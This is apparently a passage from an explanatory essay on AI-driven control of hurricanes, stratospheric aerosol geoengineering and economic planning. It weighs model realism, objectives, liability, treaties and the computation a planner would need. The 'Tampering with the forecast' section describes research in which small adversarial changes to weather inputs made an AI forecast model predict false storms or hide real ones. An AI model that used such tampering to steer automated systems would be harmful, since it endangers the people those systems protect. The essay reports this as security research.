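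The controller also had very good information. It received wind, temperature and humidity every 10 kilometres, with temperature errors of only 0.1 degrees, and it forecast the storm with the same model that produced it. Sawada and colleagues offer a way to search for weak points without guessing in advance where they are, but they don't claim to have shown that cyclones are controllable.

### Moving Hurricane Sandy in an AI model

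Searches of this kind need many forecasts, and physics-based forecasts take a lot of computing power. AI weather models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather. According to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026), they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based models. By common measures of accuracy, they forecast as well or better for up to ten days.

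In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) used Aurora, an AI weather model, to replay three disasters with a push to the atmosphere added several days before the peak. A push seven days before Hurricane Sandy reached the US coast in 2012 moved its simulated track by about 322 kilometres and kept it mostly offshore. In the simulation of the 2021 Texas freeze, the lowest temperatures were about 10°C milder. Under favourable conditions, the simulated atmospheric river of 2022 carried about 5 percent less moisture. Huang and colleagues chose two or three places for each push by calculating Lyapunov exponents, which show where neighbouring parcels of air are about to separate quickly.

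The choice of location does seem to matter. *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* (2026), which also uses Sandy and Aurora, reports that pushes at sensitive spots in the Caribbean changed the storm's track substantially more than randomly placed ones. It also identifies a sensitive corridor in the Pacific, near 165°W.

In their model, Huang and colleagues warmed the air by 6.7 to 10.4 degrees and changed its humidity by 2.3 to 3.4 grams per kilogram, though they call these changes small. They meant to imitate cloud seeding, in which aircraft release silver iodide particles into a cloud of supercooled water, droplets that are still liquid below 0°C. The particles make the droplets freeze, which releases heat. Freezing one gram of water releases 334 joules, and warming a kilogram of air by one degree takes about 1,005, so freezing a gram of supercooled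 water in each kilogram of air warms the air by about 0.3 degrees. The new ice crystals also collect vapour, which might add another half a degree. Warming the air by 6.7 to 10.4 degrees through freezing alone would take 20 to 31 grams of supercooled water per kilogram of air, but clouds usually hold about a gram or less.

Lall argues in Arizona State University's *'Weather jiujitsu' could help us combat extreme weather* that rain from seeded clouds releases terawatts of energy. But most of that heat is released when vapour condenses into cloud droplets, before any seeding takes place. Seeding adds the heat of freezing, and more if the warmed cloud grows taller and condenses more vapour. That growth could be large in an unstable cloud, but Huang and colleagues added the warming directly to Aurora and did not show that seeding could produce it. Their statement that control needs less than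 2 percent of a system's energy comes from Lorenz's toy models and doesn't apply to the Aurora runs.

Weaker pushes would have to come earlier. In Gizmodo's *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land*, MIT atmospheric scientist Kerry Emanuel describes the choice as "predictability versus energy". The less energy the operators put in, the longer they must let the push grow and the less they can know about the result. Huang told Arizona State University, for example, that Aurora correctly predicted Sandy's landfall in New York and New Jersey five days ahead, but the simulated push came two days before that forecast. The altered track still passed dangerously close to Nantucket and Cape Cod, as Emanuel pointed out, which raises questions of liability as well as safety.

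The Aurora runs are also not yet a control loop, because each one received a single push with no later measurement or correction. Lall says the next step is to show continuous control, with operators observing the effect of each push before deciding on another. He also accepts that a push could make the weather worse somewhere else.

### Do AI weather models respond realistically to a push?

AI weather models learn from past weather, and nobody has ever warmed part of the atmosphere by eight degrees to test the effect on a hurricane. So a model can forecast ordinary weather well and still be wrong about the effect of an intervention.

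There is good evidence that AI weather models respond wrongly to very small disturbances. Selz and Craig tested six models, including Aurora, with disturbances a thousandth the size of the usual uncertainty. Aurora showed none of the rapid early growth seen in the physics-based model. Some other models showed rapid growth, but it came from rounding errors and was unrelated to where rain was falling. In two models, the growth disappeared when Selz and Craig used a different type of processor. Chen and colleagues found that four newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one, also reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors poorly.

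The training data are a likely reason that the networks miss the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, point out that the data leave out small, fast processes such as individual thunderstorms. The networks learn how these processes affect the large-scale weather on average, but not how errors in them grow. To test this explanation, they trained networks on a toy atmosphere with slow and fast variables. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, missed the butterfly effect but forecast well. Networks trained on the full data showed an effect similar to the real one, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

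The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, an AI model that comes in versions with different time steps. The version that moves 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead. The version that moves one hour at a time behaved more like a physics-based model when disturbed, but its forecasts were useful only up to 2.0 days ahead. The model a forecaster would choose may therefore be poor for planning interventions.

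Leung (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, disputes that AI models lack the butterfly effect. Leung found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts of Typhoon Khanun, which followed a zigzag path in 2023, could be sensitive to small changes in the starting state. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also find that AI models are chaotic, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. The models lack the extra-fast growth of the smallest disturbances, but a storm near a fork in its path can be sensitive without it.

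These results don't refute the Sandy experiment, because its pushes were thousands of times larger than those Selz and Craig used. After the first two days, all the AI models they tested showed realistic growth rates on large scales. The first day or so is more doubtful. A patch of air several degrees too warm would rise, set off thunderstorms and send out waves before it affected the winds that steer a hurricane, and AI models are weakest at simulating these processes. It is unknown whether Aurora gets them right for such a large push.

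A search for ways to steer the weather could also find a quirk of the model instead of a weak point in the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting states of GraphCast, another AI model, to find the ones that gave the best forecasts. This cut the ten-day error by 86 percent on average, and the forecasts stayed useful beyond 30 days, which they take as a challenge to the two-week limit. When they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error fell by only 21 percent. Some of the improvement carried over, but much of it seems to have depended on GraphCast. A steering push found in one model could likewise lose most of its effect in another model or in the real atmosphere.

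Physics-based models sometimes fail visibly. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) searched for interventions that would reduce rain, using a simple test to set limits on them. In a realistic simulation, interventions within those limits sometimes broke the model's physical consistency and stopped the run. A neural network will usually return a forecast even for an impossible atmosphere, and that forecast may look normal.

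### Rain that moves next door

In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) tried to keep the search within plausible weather. They used GenCast, an AI model that produces each forecast by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. At each step, their method nudges the emerging forecast towards less rain in a chosen area, and GenCast's next step pulls the result back towards the kind of weather in its training data. The intervention is the difference between the nudged and ordinary forecasts. The method changes only temperature and wind, because Ueyama and colleagues expect that the sea would soon replace any moisture that operators removed over the open ocean.

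They applied it to all 219 cases of extreme rain in 2022 that met their threshold, in places including Japan, Brazil and India. Forecast rain in the target areas, each about four degrees of latitude across, fell by 31 percent on average with the weakest setting and 85 percent with the strongest. A search took 8.4 seconds per event, fast enough to repeat whenever a new forecast arrives.

In the examples Ueyama and colleagues mapped, some of the rain moved to neighbouring regions. They consider this a strength of the method, since moist air that doesn't produce rain in one place is likely to do so nearby. For comparison, they ran a method others had designed to tamper with forecasts. It removed 95 percent of the rain, and in some cases the water vanished from the map.

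Greater realism does not make the method better for people in the neighbouring region, though. Ueyama and colleagues averaged side effects over the whole globe outside the target, so a flood in the next valley would hardly change the result. To protect the neighbours, an operator would have to add their rainfall to the objective, just as somebody has to add the salmon to the objective of a dam. Because the water still has to go somewhere, it is unclear how much rain the method could then remove.

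When Ueyama and colleagues tested the interventions in GraphCast, rain decreased clearly in their examples from India and Brazil and partly in the one from Japan. That makes it less likely that the method only exploits quirks of GenCast, but the two models learned from much the same past weather and may share the same errors. They did not test the interventions in a physics-based model, where they say badly balanced changes could quickly die out. They also do not identify a physical means of changing temperature and wind over such an area on request.

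### What aircraft and drones can do

People have already tried to weaken real hurricanes. On 16 September 1961, according to Sawada and colleagues, an aircraft carrying eight canisters of silver iodide flew into the eyewall of Hurricane Esther, and another aircraft then measured less wind energy near it. The US government followed up with Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 into the early 1980s. Crews seeded four hurricanes on eight days, and on four of them the winds fell by 10 to 30 percent.

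Later observations removed most of the reason for optimism. They showed that hurricanes contain a lot of natural ice and little supercooled water, so seeding had little to freeze. Unseeded hurricanes also often form a new eyewall outside the old one and weaken for a while, which is what seeding was supposed to cause. With so few storms to study, the researchers could not tell whether seeding had weakened a hurricane or it had weakened naturally.

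Seeding works better in winter clouds over mountains. According to Huang and colleagues, SNOWIE, a 2017 field experiment in Idaho, gave the first unambiguous evidence of the whole chain from the release of silver iodide to snow on the ground. The seeding aircraft flew back and forth across the wind, and radar showed snow forming in the same zigzag lines. Katja Friedrich of the University of Colorado Boulder and her colleagues later estimated that three seeding flights produced about 700,000 cubic metres of water. That is useful to a water company, but only a twentieth of the extra water that operators may hold in Lake Mendocino.

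The American start-up Rainmaker releases silver iodide from drones instead of crewed aircraft, and argues that modern radar can show how much precipitation it adds. Drones may make seeding cheaper and more precise, but they don't increase the amount of supercooled water in a cloud. Proving that seeding worked can also be harder than it was in SNOWIE, where the zigzag lines stood out because the clouds were producing little snow by themselves. In a storm that is already snowing, the company has to estimate how much would have fallen anyway, and a small error in that estimate can be larger than the amount that seeding added.

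An AI system could probably run this kind of seeding today. It could use radar and forecasts to find clouds with enough supercooled water, send drones to them and check the result, with or without a person approving each flight. The effect would be some extra snow on a mountain range on suitable days. No existing actuator could steer a hurricane or break up a deadly freeze, and better AI alone would not change that. It could reduce the energy needed by finding places where the weather is more sensitive to a push, but only up to the point where the butterfly effect made the outcome unpredictable.

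Some governments think the goal is worth pursuing anyway. Japan's Moonshot Goal 8, a public research programme that helped fund both Sawada's and Ueyama's work, aims to demonstrate by 2050 that weather modification is feasible. Lall proposes to start with a storm in the southern hemisphere that will stay over the ocean. One such trial would provide little evidence that the intervention worked, because official forecasts of a hurricane's position five days ahead are typically wrong by a few hundred kilometres. A storm that ended up 322 kilometres off its predicted track could have gone there by itself. Researchers would need to seed a random selection from many storms and compare them with the rest.

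Before any trials at sea, researchers could run a much cheaper test by repeating the Sandy experiment with a warming of half a degree, in a physics-based model detailed enough to simulate thunderstorms. If the hurricane still changed course in a predictable direction, the case for sea trials would be far stronger. Otherwise, supporters of the idea would need a more powerful way to alter the weather than cloud seeding.

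## What are the dangers of letting an AI system manage weather or climate?

Cooling the whole planet would take less precision than steering a storm, and the technology is closer to being available. In stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would form tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in the same way. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the world cooled by about half a degree for a year or two. Nobody has yet tried aerosol injection on a scale that would change the climate, so researchers rely on simulations to study how to control it.

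### A thermostat with three settings

The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so a programme would have to keep replacing them, and could change the amounts each time. Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017), in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, built a control loop around this that many later studies have used. It holds three quantities at their 2020 values:

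T0 = average of T(ψ)
T1 = average of T(ψ) × sin ψ
T2 = average of T(ψ) × ½(3 sin²ψ − 1)

Here T(ψ) is the temperature at latitude ψ, and the averages weight each latitude by its area. T0 is the global mean. T1 rises when the northern hemisphere warms more than the southern, because sin ψ is positive in the north and negative in the south. T2 rises when the poles warm more than the equator. Greenhouse gases raise all three. A controller that tracked only T0 could keep the global average steady while the Arctic went on warming, or cool one hemisphere too much and shift the tropical rains.

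After each simulated year, the controller compares the three quantities with their targets and sets the next year's injections at 15 and 30 degrees north and south, as Richter, Visioni and colleagues (2022) explain in *Assessing Responses and Impacts of Solar climate intervention on the Earth system*. It is a proportional-integral controller with a planned starting point, a standard design in engineering. For each target, it calculates roughly this:

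cooling = planned amount + a × this year's error + b × sum of all errors so far

The plan comes from earlier simulations, and the constants a and b set how strongly the controller reacts to errors. If the plan is too weak and the world stays 0.1 degrees above the target, the sum of the errors grows by 0.1 every year, and injections rise until the error disappears. The controller can therefore work with a poor model. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (Cavraro, 2024) gives this as the main argument for feedback.

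In the simulations, the controller met all three targets throughout, even with very high greenhouse gas emissions. By 2099 it was injecting 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, roughly three times what Pinatubo released. Richter and colleagues consider that emissions scenario too pessimistic, and their own simulations start in 2035 with moderate emissions. The targets were annual averages, so the controller cooled summers too much and winters too little. Rainfall, which no target covered, also weakened.

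### Training a controller on a copy of the climate

A controller with three targets and four injection sites leaves out most of what people care about. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold, 2019) proposed a controller that would choose how much aerosol to inject into each of 73 latitude bands every year. With ten possible amounts per band, it would have 10^73 combinations to choose from.

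Reinforcement learning needs a great deal of practice, and their climate model, HadCM3, took about 15 hours to simulate a year, so a ten-year practice run would have taken about six days. They therefore proposed an emulator, a neural network trained to imitate HadCM3 using 2,000 samples of its output under random aerosol patterns. The emulator would take one year's sea ice, temperature, ocean heat and aerosol and predict the next year's climate in milliseconds. The controller would practise on the emulator, and the researchers would then check its strategy in HadCM3 or other full climate models.

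In *Utilizing AI emulators to Model Stratospheric Aerosol Injections*, Agrawal and Schroder de Witt (2023) proposed alternating between improving the emulator and training a controller, but they had not yet trained one. Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025) reported the first working controller trained by reinforcement learning in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it directly in a simple climate model, without an emulator, and it set the aerosol in seven latitude bands every month. After 34 practice runs of 30 years each, its score for deviations from the present climate had improved from −400 to −99, compared with −124 for the best constant layer of aerosol. They did not compare it with Kravitz and colleagues' controller, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning improves on the older method.

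Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, used a climate model that can calculate directly how a small change in each control affects the result, which avoids trial and error. They warmed the simulated oceans by 4 degrees, then let an optimiser cool five bands of ocean, making a new plan every eight days. This removed 92 percent of the warming over land. The calculation becomes unreliable beyond about two weeks because the atmosphere is chaotic, but a series of short plans still held the climate near its target for years. The optimiser changed sea temperatures directly, so the experiment leaves out the hard part, which is getting aerosols to produce that pattern of cooling.

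### Whose rain counts?

Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold suggested this reward for each year:

reward = −max over all places [αP × |change in rainfall| + αT × |change in temperature|]

The formula measures changes from the pre-industrial average and counts only the worst-affected place. Choosing it already settles most of the political decisions. The ratio of αP to αT sets how much lost rain is as bad as a degree of warming. Because the formula uses absolute values, it treats extra rain as being as bad as missing rain, even in a desert. Aiming for the pre-industrial average would also undo warming that some cold countries may prefer to keep.

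An AI controller may choose a different plan if it minimises the average loss across regions instead of the largest loss in any one region. Suppose one plan cuts rainfall by 20 percent in one of ten regions and leaves the others alone, while a second cuts it by 5 percent in all ten. The average loss is 2 percent under the first plan and 5 percent under the second, so a controller that minimises the average picks the first. It would pick the second if it were set to protect the worst-off region, because no region would lose more than 5 percent. More data or better AI would not settle which objective is right. Kravitz and colleagues call choosing the objectives "a task that we are not qualified to undertake".

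Dubey and colleagues showed how much the choice of objective can matter. They ran their optimiser with two objectives, the average temperature over land and the pattern of temperature from place to place, and both removed over 90 percent of the average land warming. With the first, the optimiser put a third of its cooling on the equatorial ocean, and the extra tropical rain caused by the warming became a shortage of about the same size. With the second, the error in equatorial rainfall was almost ten times smaller, although neither objective included rainfall.

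A government could also choose to leave other countries out of the objective. In one of Quan's experiments, the reward covered only surface temperature within 30 degrees of the equator, as it might if tropical countries acted together against dangerous heat. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold worried that a rich country could fix its own climate and disrupt the Indian monsoon. If two governments ran separate controllers with different targets, each controller would keep correcting for what the other did.

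### When the learned model is wrong

A controller trained on an emulator can end up exploiting the emulator's errors, just as a search for ways to steer storms can. It also deliberately creates conditions missing from the historical record. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that this record covers only one version of the planet's history, in which greenhouse gases and pollution changed together. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) found that emulators performed worse the further conditions moved from their training data.

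Some known errors in AI climate emulators affect what an aerosol controller would need to get right. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) tested eight emulators and found that most simulated a cooling stratosphere with nothing in their inputs to cause it. In *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, Zhang (2026) found that every emulator tested quickly lost the effect of past rainfall, which real soil stores as moisture. A controller trained on such an emulator could underestimate how long droughts last.

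When Dubey and colleagues warmed the oceans in LUCIE, an AI emulator, the land warmed by only 1.8 degrees, compared with 3.8 in their physics-based model. The optimiser also produced a different plan with LUCIE. It put the strongest cooling in the subtropics and the weakest at 45 degrees north, where the plan from the physics-based model had the strongest. The LUCIE plan looked good in LUCIE, where it removed 82 percent of the land warming, but Dubey and colleagues did not test it in the other models, so nobody knows how well it would have worked there. They did test the physics-based model's plan in LUCIE and a third model, and in both it beat uniform cooling on temperature and rainfall.

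The obvious safeguard is to run a plan in other models, which takes little computing compared with training. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends a similar check for AI agents that choose emissions policies, in which their choices are replayed in the original simulator. Better training data also help. *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026) reduced an emulator's errors by choosing the scenarios it learned from. An emulator may not even be necessary. Quan and colleagues estimate that training in a state-of-the-art climate model would take about two months on 2,000 processors, which a government planning to cool the planet could easily afford.

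None of this protects against errors that all the models share. Feedback from the real climate would eventually correct them, but for rainfall that could take decades. If a region's rainfall varies by 20 percent from year to year, the average of n years is uncertain by about 20/√n percent. A lasting 5 percent drop in rainfall would exceed twice that uncertainty only after 64 years.

### Who caused the flood?

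Researchers can simulate the same year with and without an intervention, but on the real planet they can observe only one of the two. In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) tested how soon climate data could be used to identify which of five injection strategies was in use, when all five had the same global temperature target. A classifier needed about 8 to 14 years of simulated data. At best it was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and it was trained and tested on simulations from the same climate model.

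Satellites would detect the aerosol much sooner, so a large programme could hardly stay secret. Linking the programme to a particular disaster would be harder. Suppose that, according to models, a certain flood had a 1 percent chance each year without the programme and has a 1.5 percent chance with it. A third of such floods would then be due to the programme, but nobody could tell which ones. A court that asks whether the programme more likely than not caused the flood would reject every claim, because the chance is only one in three. A compensation fund could pay a third of each loss instead, but both sides would first have to accept the models, which are least reliable for regional rainfall.

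Such disputes have already begun over much smaller interventions. When floods in Texas killed more than 130 people in July 2025, many people blamed the cloud-seeding company Rainmaker, which had operated two days earlier and more than 150 kilometres away. Meteorologists rejected the accusation because seeding cannot produce nearly that much rain. If an AI system could move storms and some of their rain, that defence would no longer be available. Lawyers would also have to decide whether to sue the developer, the operator or the government that chose the objective.

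### If the programme stops

Aerosols hide the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so if the injections end, the hidden warming arrives within years. A simple energy balance shows how fast:

C × dT/dt = F − b × T

T is the warming after the stop, and F is the heating that the aerosol had been cancelling, say 3 watts per square metre. C is the heat capacity of the upper ocean, about 8 in matching units, and b is the heat lost to space and the deep ocean for each degree of warming, about 2. The solution is T = 1.5 × (1 − e^(−t/4)), with t in years after the aerosol has gone. The world would warm by 0.3 degrees in the first year and 1.1 degrees in five. Averaged over those five years, the warming would be roughly eight times as fast as today's rate of about a quarter of a degree per decade. Farmers, cities and wildlife would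 have little time to adapt.

A more detailed model gives a similar figure. When Quan and colleagues abruptly doubled the carbon dioxide in it, the simulated climate warmed by 1.5 degrees in about five years. Suddenly losing an aerosol layer that offsets a doubling of carbon dioxide should have much the same effect.

A software failure alone would probably not cause this. If the controller broke down, crews could repeat last year's injections while engineers repaired it, and the climate would barely drift. A stop that lasts for years is more likely to come from a war, an economic collapse or a new government that opposes the programme. AI could still add to the danger indirectly. If a good controller made injections seem so safe that governments put off cutting emissions, F would keep growing and a stop would do more harm.

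Starting late carries a different risk. When Quan's controller began after the world had already warmed, it learned to use about 50% more aerosol at first and then cut back, because the extra aerosol cools the ocean faster. This strategy makes sense as optimisation, but it would deliver the largest doses when operators had the least experience of how the real climate responds.

### Tampering with the forecast

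An attacker might be able to mislead an AI controller by tampering with its weather data, without access to the controller itself. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) showed that small, deliberate changes to weather measurements could make the AI weather model GenCast predict false extreme events or miss real ones. The changes affected less than 0.1 percent of the measurements, comparable to corrupting the data from one of nearly a hundred weather satellites. In one test, the changes moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. A statistical check caught only about 3 percent of the attacks, even under conditions that favoured the defender.

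Imgrund and colleagues altered the combined picture of the atmosphere that goes into GenCast, rather than sending false data through a real weather service. An attacker would also have to keep the deception going with each new forecast. Comparing the result with a physics-based forecast would help, but if forecasters do this only when the AI model predicts something extreme, they won't check when an attack has hidden a storm.

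Human forecasters can catch a false forecast because they also look at radar and other models. If forecasts trigger actions automatically, anyone who can change a forecast can influence the action. At a reservoir like Lake Mendocino, a forecast altered to hide a storm could lead an automatic controller to keep the lake full just before a flood, even with every gate and computer at the dam working normally. A system that steered storms would be even more vulnerable, since a false forecast could make it push a harmless storm towards a city. Aerosol injection is much less vulnerable because its controller uses yearly averages of measured temperature, so an attacker would have to falsify readings from thermometers and satellites around the world for years.

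### What the law covers

Despite von Neumann's doubts about a ban, governments agreed on a partial one. The United States had seeded clouds over Vietnam and Laos from 1967 to 1972 to make enemy supply routes impassable. In 1977 countries began signing the Environmental Modification Convention, which prohibits military or other hostile use of techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes. The ban applies if the effects on another member state are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Under the treaty's accompanying understandings, "widespread" means several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" means months, or about a season. A steered hurricane or a diverted monsoon would easily meet these thresholds. About 80 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China.

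The convention explicitly exempts peaceful use. If a government's AI controller dries out a neighbouring country's fields because its objective does not include that country's rainfall, the government has not broken the convention unless it intended harm. The convention does not require governments to announce a programme, assess its effects or compensate anyone. Member states can take complaints to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

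Other rules do little to fill the gap. Under customary international law, states must take care not to cause serious harm across borders, but a victim would still have to prove what caused the harm. In 2010, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity called for restraint on large-scale climate engineering, but their decision is not binding and the United States is not a member. American law requires companies to report weather modification to NOAA but not to get a federal permit.

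### The case for control

Weather and warming already kill many people. The World Meteorological Organization counts just over two million deaths from weather, climate and water disasters between 1970 and 2021. The World Health Organization puts deaths from heat at about 489,000 a year in the first two decades of this century. Like deliberate climate control, greenhouse gas emissions alter everybody's weather without their consent, and their victims struggle to prove who caused a flood. Supporters can therefore argue that a controlled climate should be compared with the one people will otherwise get, and that requiring only climate control to be proven harmless favours the more dangerous option.

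If governments decide to cool the planet, optimising the pattern of cooling could spare people some of the side effects. With the same total cooling, Dubey's optimised pattern reduced the squared error in land temperature 27-fold, compared with 21-fold for uniform cooling. For rainfall, the reductions were about 10-fold and 7-fold. But aerosols would not remove the carbon dioxide that makes the oceans more acidic, and a sudden stop would remain a threat for as long as that gas stayed in the atmosphere.

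Even if cooling the planet is justified, that doesn't justify letting an AI system run the programme. Dubey and colleagues found that holding their optimiser's plan constant at its average worked about as well as letting it change over time. Their simulated warming was constant too, so a real programme would need adjusting as emissions changed, but simulations by Kravitz and colleagues suggest that yearly adjustments would be enough. That leaves months for scientists to test each year's plan in several models and for governments to debate it. AI could design the plans without having the authority to carry them out. If storm steering ever became possible, there would be only hours for the same review, so the pressure to let an AI system decide would be much stronger.

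## Could an AI system run a national economy?

The climate controller that Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold proposed would set 73 numbers a year. The economist Alec Nove put the number of distinct products in the Soviet economy of 1983 at 12 million, counting each type of ball bearing separately, and a planner would have had to set at least one number for each. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether any planner could do this well, in what they call the socialist calculation debate.

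Critics of planning often merge three objections: that the calculation is too long, that the planner cannot get the information, and that nobody can say what the plan should aim for. Better AI helps a great deal with the calculation, somewhat with getting the information, and hardly at all with choosing the aim.

### Prices without a market

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the Austrian economist Mises (1920) accepted that a socialist government could decide whether it preferred 1,000 hectolitres of wine or 500 of oil, but doubted that it could find the cheapest way to produce them. Suppose a factory can make a pump from 10 kilograms of copper with 2 hours of machine time, or from 4 kilograms with 5 hours. Using more copper is cheaper only if an hour on the machine is worth more than 2 kilograms of copper. In a market, the manager can look up both prices, which depend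 on what everybody else would pay for copper and machines. If the state owns all the copper and all the machines, nobody trades them, so they have no prices. Mises concluded that rational production would be impossible.

The Polish economist Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, answered that a socialist economy could find its prices by trial and error. The planners start with any set of prices, raise the price of whatever is short and lower the price of whatever piles up. This is a control loop:

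new price = old price + a × (demand − supply)

Suppose demand is 100 − 4p, supply is 6p, and planners repeatedly change the price p by a times the gap between demand and supply. The two match at a price of 10. Starting from 8, with a = 0.05, the price rises to 9, then 9.5, and settles towards 10. With a = 0.25, it jumps to 13, falls to 5.5 and swings more and more widely. The planners therefore need to know roughly how strongly people respond to prices.

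In "The Computer and the Market" (1967), Lange wrote that he would now put the equations on a computer and have the answer in less than a second. He called the market a slow computing device of the pre-electronic age that causes booms and slumps before reaching an answer. But he conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and planners would have to leave those to the market.

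By then the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had worked out how to calculate a plan and its prices together, using linear programming:

choose y to maximise v · y, subject to C y ≤ x

Here y lists how much to make of each product, v the value of one unit of each, and x the available resources. The table C shows how much of each resource one unit of each product uses. The solution also gives every resource a shadow price, which is how much the total value would rise if the economy had one more unit of it. The pump factory could use the shadow prices of copper and machine time to choose its method. So a planner who knows v, C and x and can finish the calculation can produce usable prices without a market, contrary to what Mises claimed.

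### How long would the calculation take?

The statistician Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated the computing time. For n products and m constraints, the best guaranteed methods he cites need a number of steps proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

where ε is the error the planner will accept. The cost therefore grows roughly as n^3.5. For 12 million products that is about 6 × 10^24 operations, or 70 days on a supercomputer that does 10^18 a second. With as many constraints as products and an error of one in a million, the rest of the formula raises this to more than seven years.

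Twelve million is also too low a count of products, because the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. A coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. With a thousand locations, the computation required rises by a factor of about 30 billion.

But the formula gives an upper limit for the hardest problems, and practical ones are often far easier. Shalizi notes that commercial software in 2012 could solve problems with 12 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer. He generously cut the time to one second, applied the same growth rate, and got about a thousand years for a plan with a thousand locations. The growth rate is the weak step in this estimate, because nearly all the entries in C are zero. A pump, for example, needs copper and steel but no flour.

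Newer methods take advantage of this by starting with a guess and improving it by repeatedly multiplying by C, skipping the zeros. Suppose each product uses 100 inputs, the method needs 100,000 rounds with four operations per input, and the supercomputer reaches 1 percent of its top speed, which is typical for sparse problems.

| What the plan covers | Variables | Time by the worst-case formula | Time by the sparse estimate |
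| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 million products | 12 million | 70 days | 0.05 seconds |
| The same, in 1,000 places | 12 billion | 6 billion years | 50 seconds |
| The same, for each of 52 weeks | 620 billion | 6 million billion years | 40 minutes |

The number of rounds is a guess that nobody can guarantee for a real economy. Even with a thousand times as many rounds, the largest plan would take about a month. In 2025, Google researchers published a test of one such method, PDLP. On a single machine, it came within 1 percent of the best answer in 8 of 11 problems with between 125 million and 6.3 billion non-zero entries. Each run could take up to six days.

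In a follow-up essay, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi (2012) doubted that sparsity would help much, because a tangled problem is hard to divide among many processors. That doubt carries less weight now, because multiplication is easier to divide. His reply to the computer scientist Paul Cockshott holds up better. Cockshott argued in 1990 that a computer could work out a sparse plan in time proportional to k × n × log(1/ε), where k is the average number of inputs per product. Shalizi pointed out that this method starts with a fixed list of outputs and one fixed way to make each, then adds up the resources required. It does not choose between the two ways of making a pump, which was the decision Mises cared about.

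Fixed costs make an economy harder to plan than its size does. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and most of its fuel whether it carries one passenger or 200, so the plan has to include the whole flight or none of it. Fifty such yes-or-no choices allow about 10^15 combinations. Software can rule out most of them and often finds a plan close to the best, but no known method does this quickly for every problem of this kind. Markets aren't guaranteed to get close to the best outcome either, because large fixed costs tend to produce monopolies. A planner willing to settle for a workable plan could probably compute one today.

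### What the planner would need to know

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought that gathering the necessary knowledge was a bigger problem than the calculation. This knowledge is scattered among people who each know something about a particular place and moment, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine. Statistics lose it because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of firms use less, though hardly any of them know why.

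AI weakens part of this argument. A ministry in 1945 received tables of statistics, but an AI system could read every invoice, delivery record and maintenance log in the country, and detect an idle machine from its electricity use. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued in 2025 that AI can turn local know-how into data that others can use, and can process much more of that data in one place, which would favour more centralised control.

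Some information would still be unavailable to the planner, because managers have reason to lie if it uses their answers against them. A manager who can produce 100 tonnes, but expects a target of 110 next year if she does, will report a capacity of 90. Sensors can measure what the factory makes, but not what it could have made if everybody had tried harder. Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way to deal with such lies. Managers could also use AI to make their lies more convincing.

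Some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody takes a risk. Data can't show, for example, whether people will want a kind of product they have never seen. The economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argued in 2023 that competition creates this knowledge, so a planner who abolished competition would have less of it to collect. An AI planner could run experiments, but it would also have to fund ideas that its own forecasts rated as poor. If it gave many independent groups money to fund such ideas, it would have recreated something much like investors.

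Defenders of planning have tried to keep some of the feedback that markets provide. In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell proposed paying people in tokens for hours worked. Shops would set token prices at the level that just sold all their stock. If a shirt that took two hours of labour sold for three tokens, planners would make more shirts, and if it sold for one, they would make fewer. Planners would learn what shoppers want from the existing range, but not which new products to try.

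Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski (2019) cite Walmart as an example of large-scale planning because it plans the movement of a vast range of goods without an internal market. Mises had already answered a version of this argument in 1920. He called the state enterprises of his day an oasis inside a market economy, able to calculate because they bought at market prices and could copy private firms. Walmart also operates inside a market economy, so its example shows that very large plans can work, but not that they would work without an outside market to supply prices.

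### Who decides what the plan is for?

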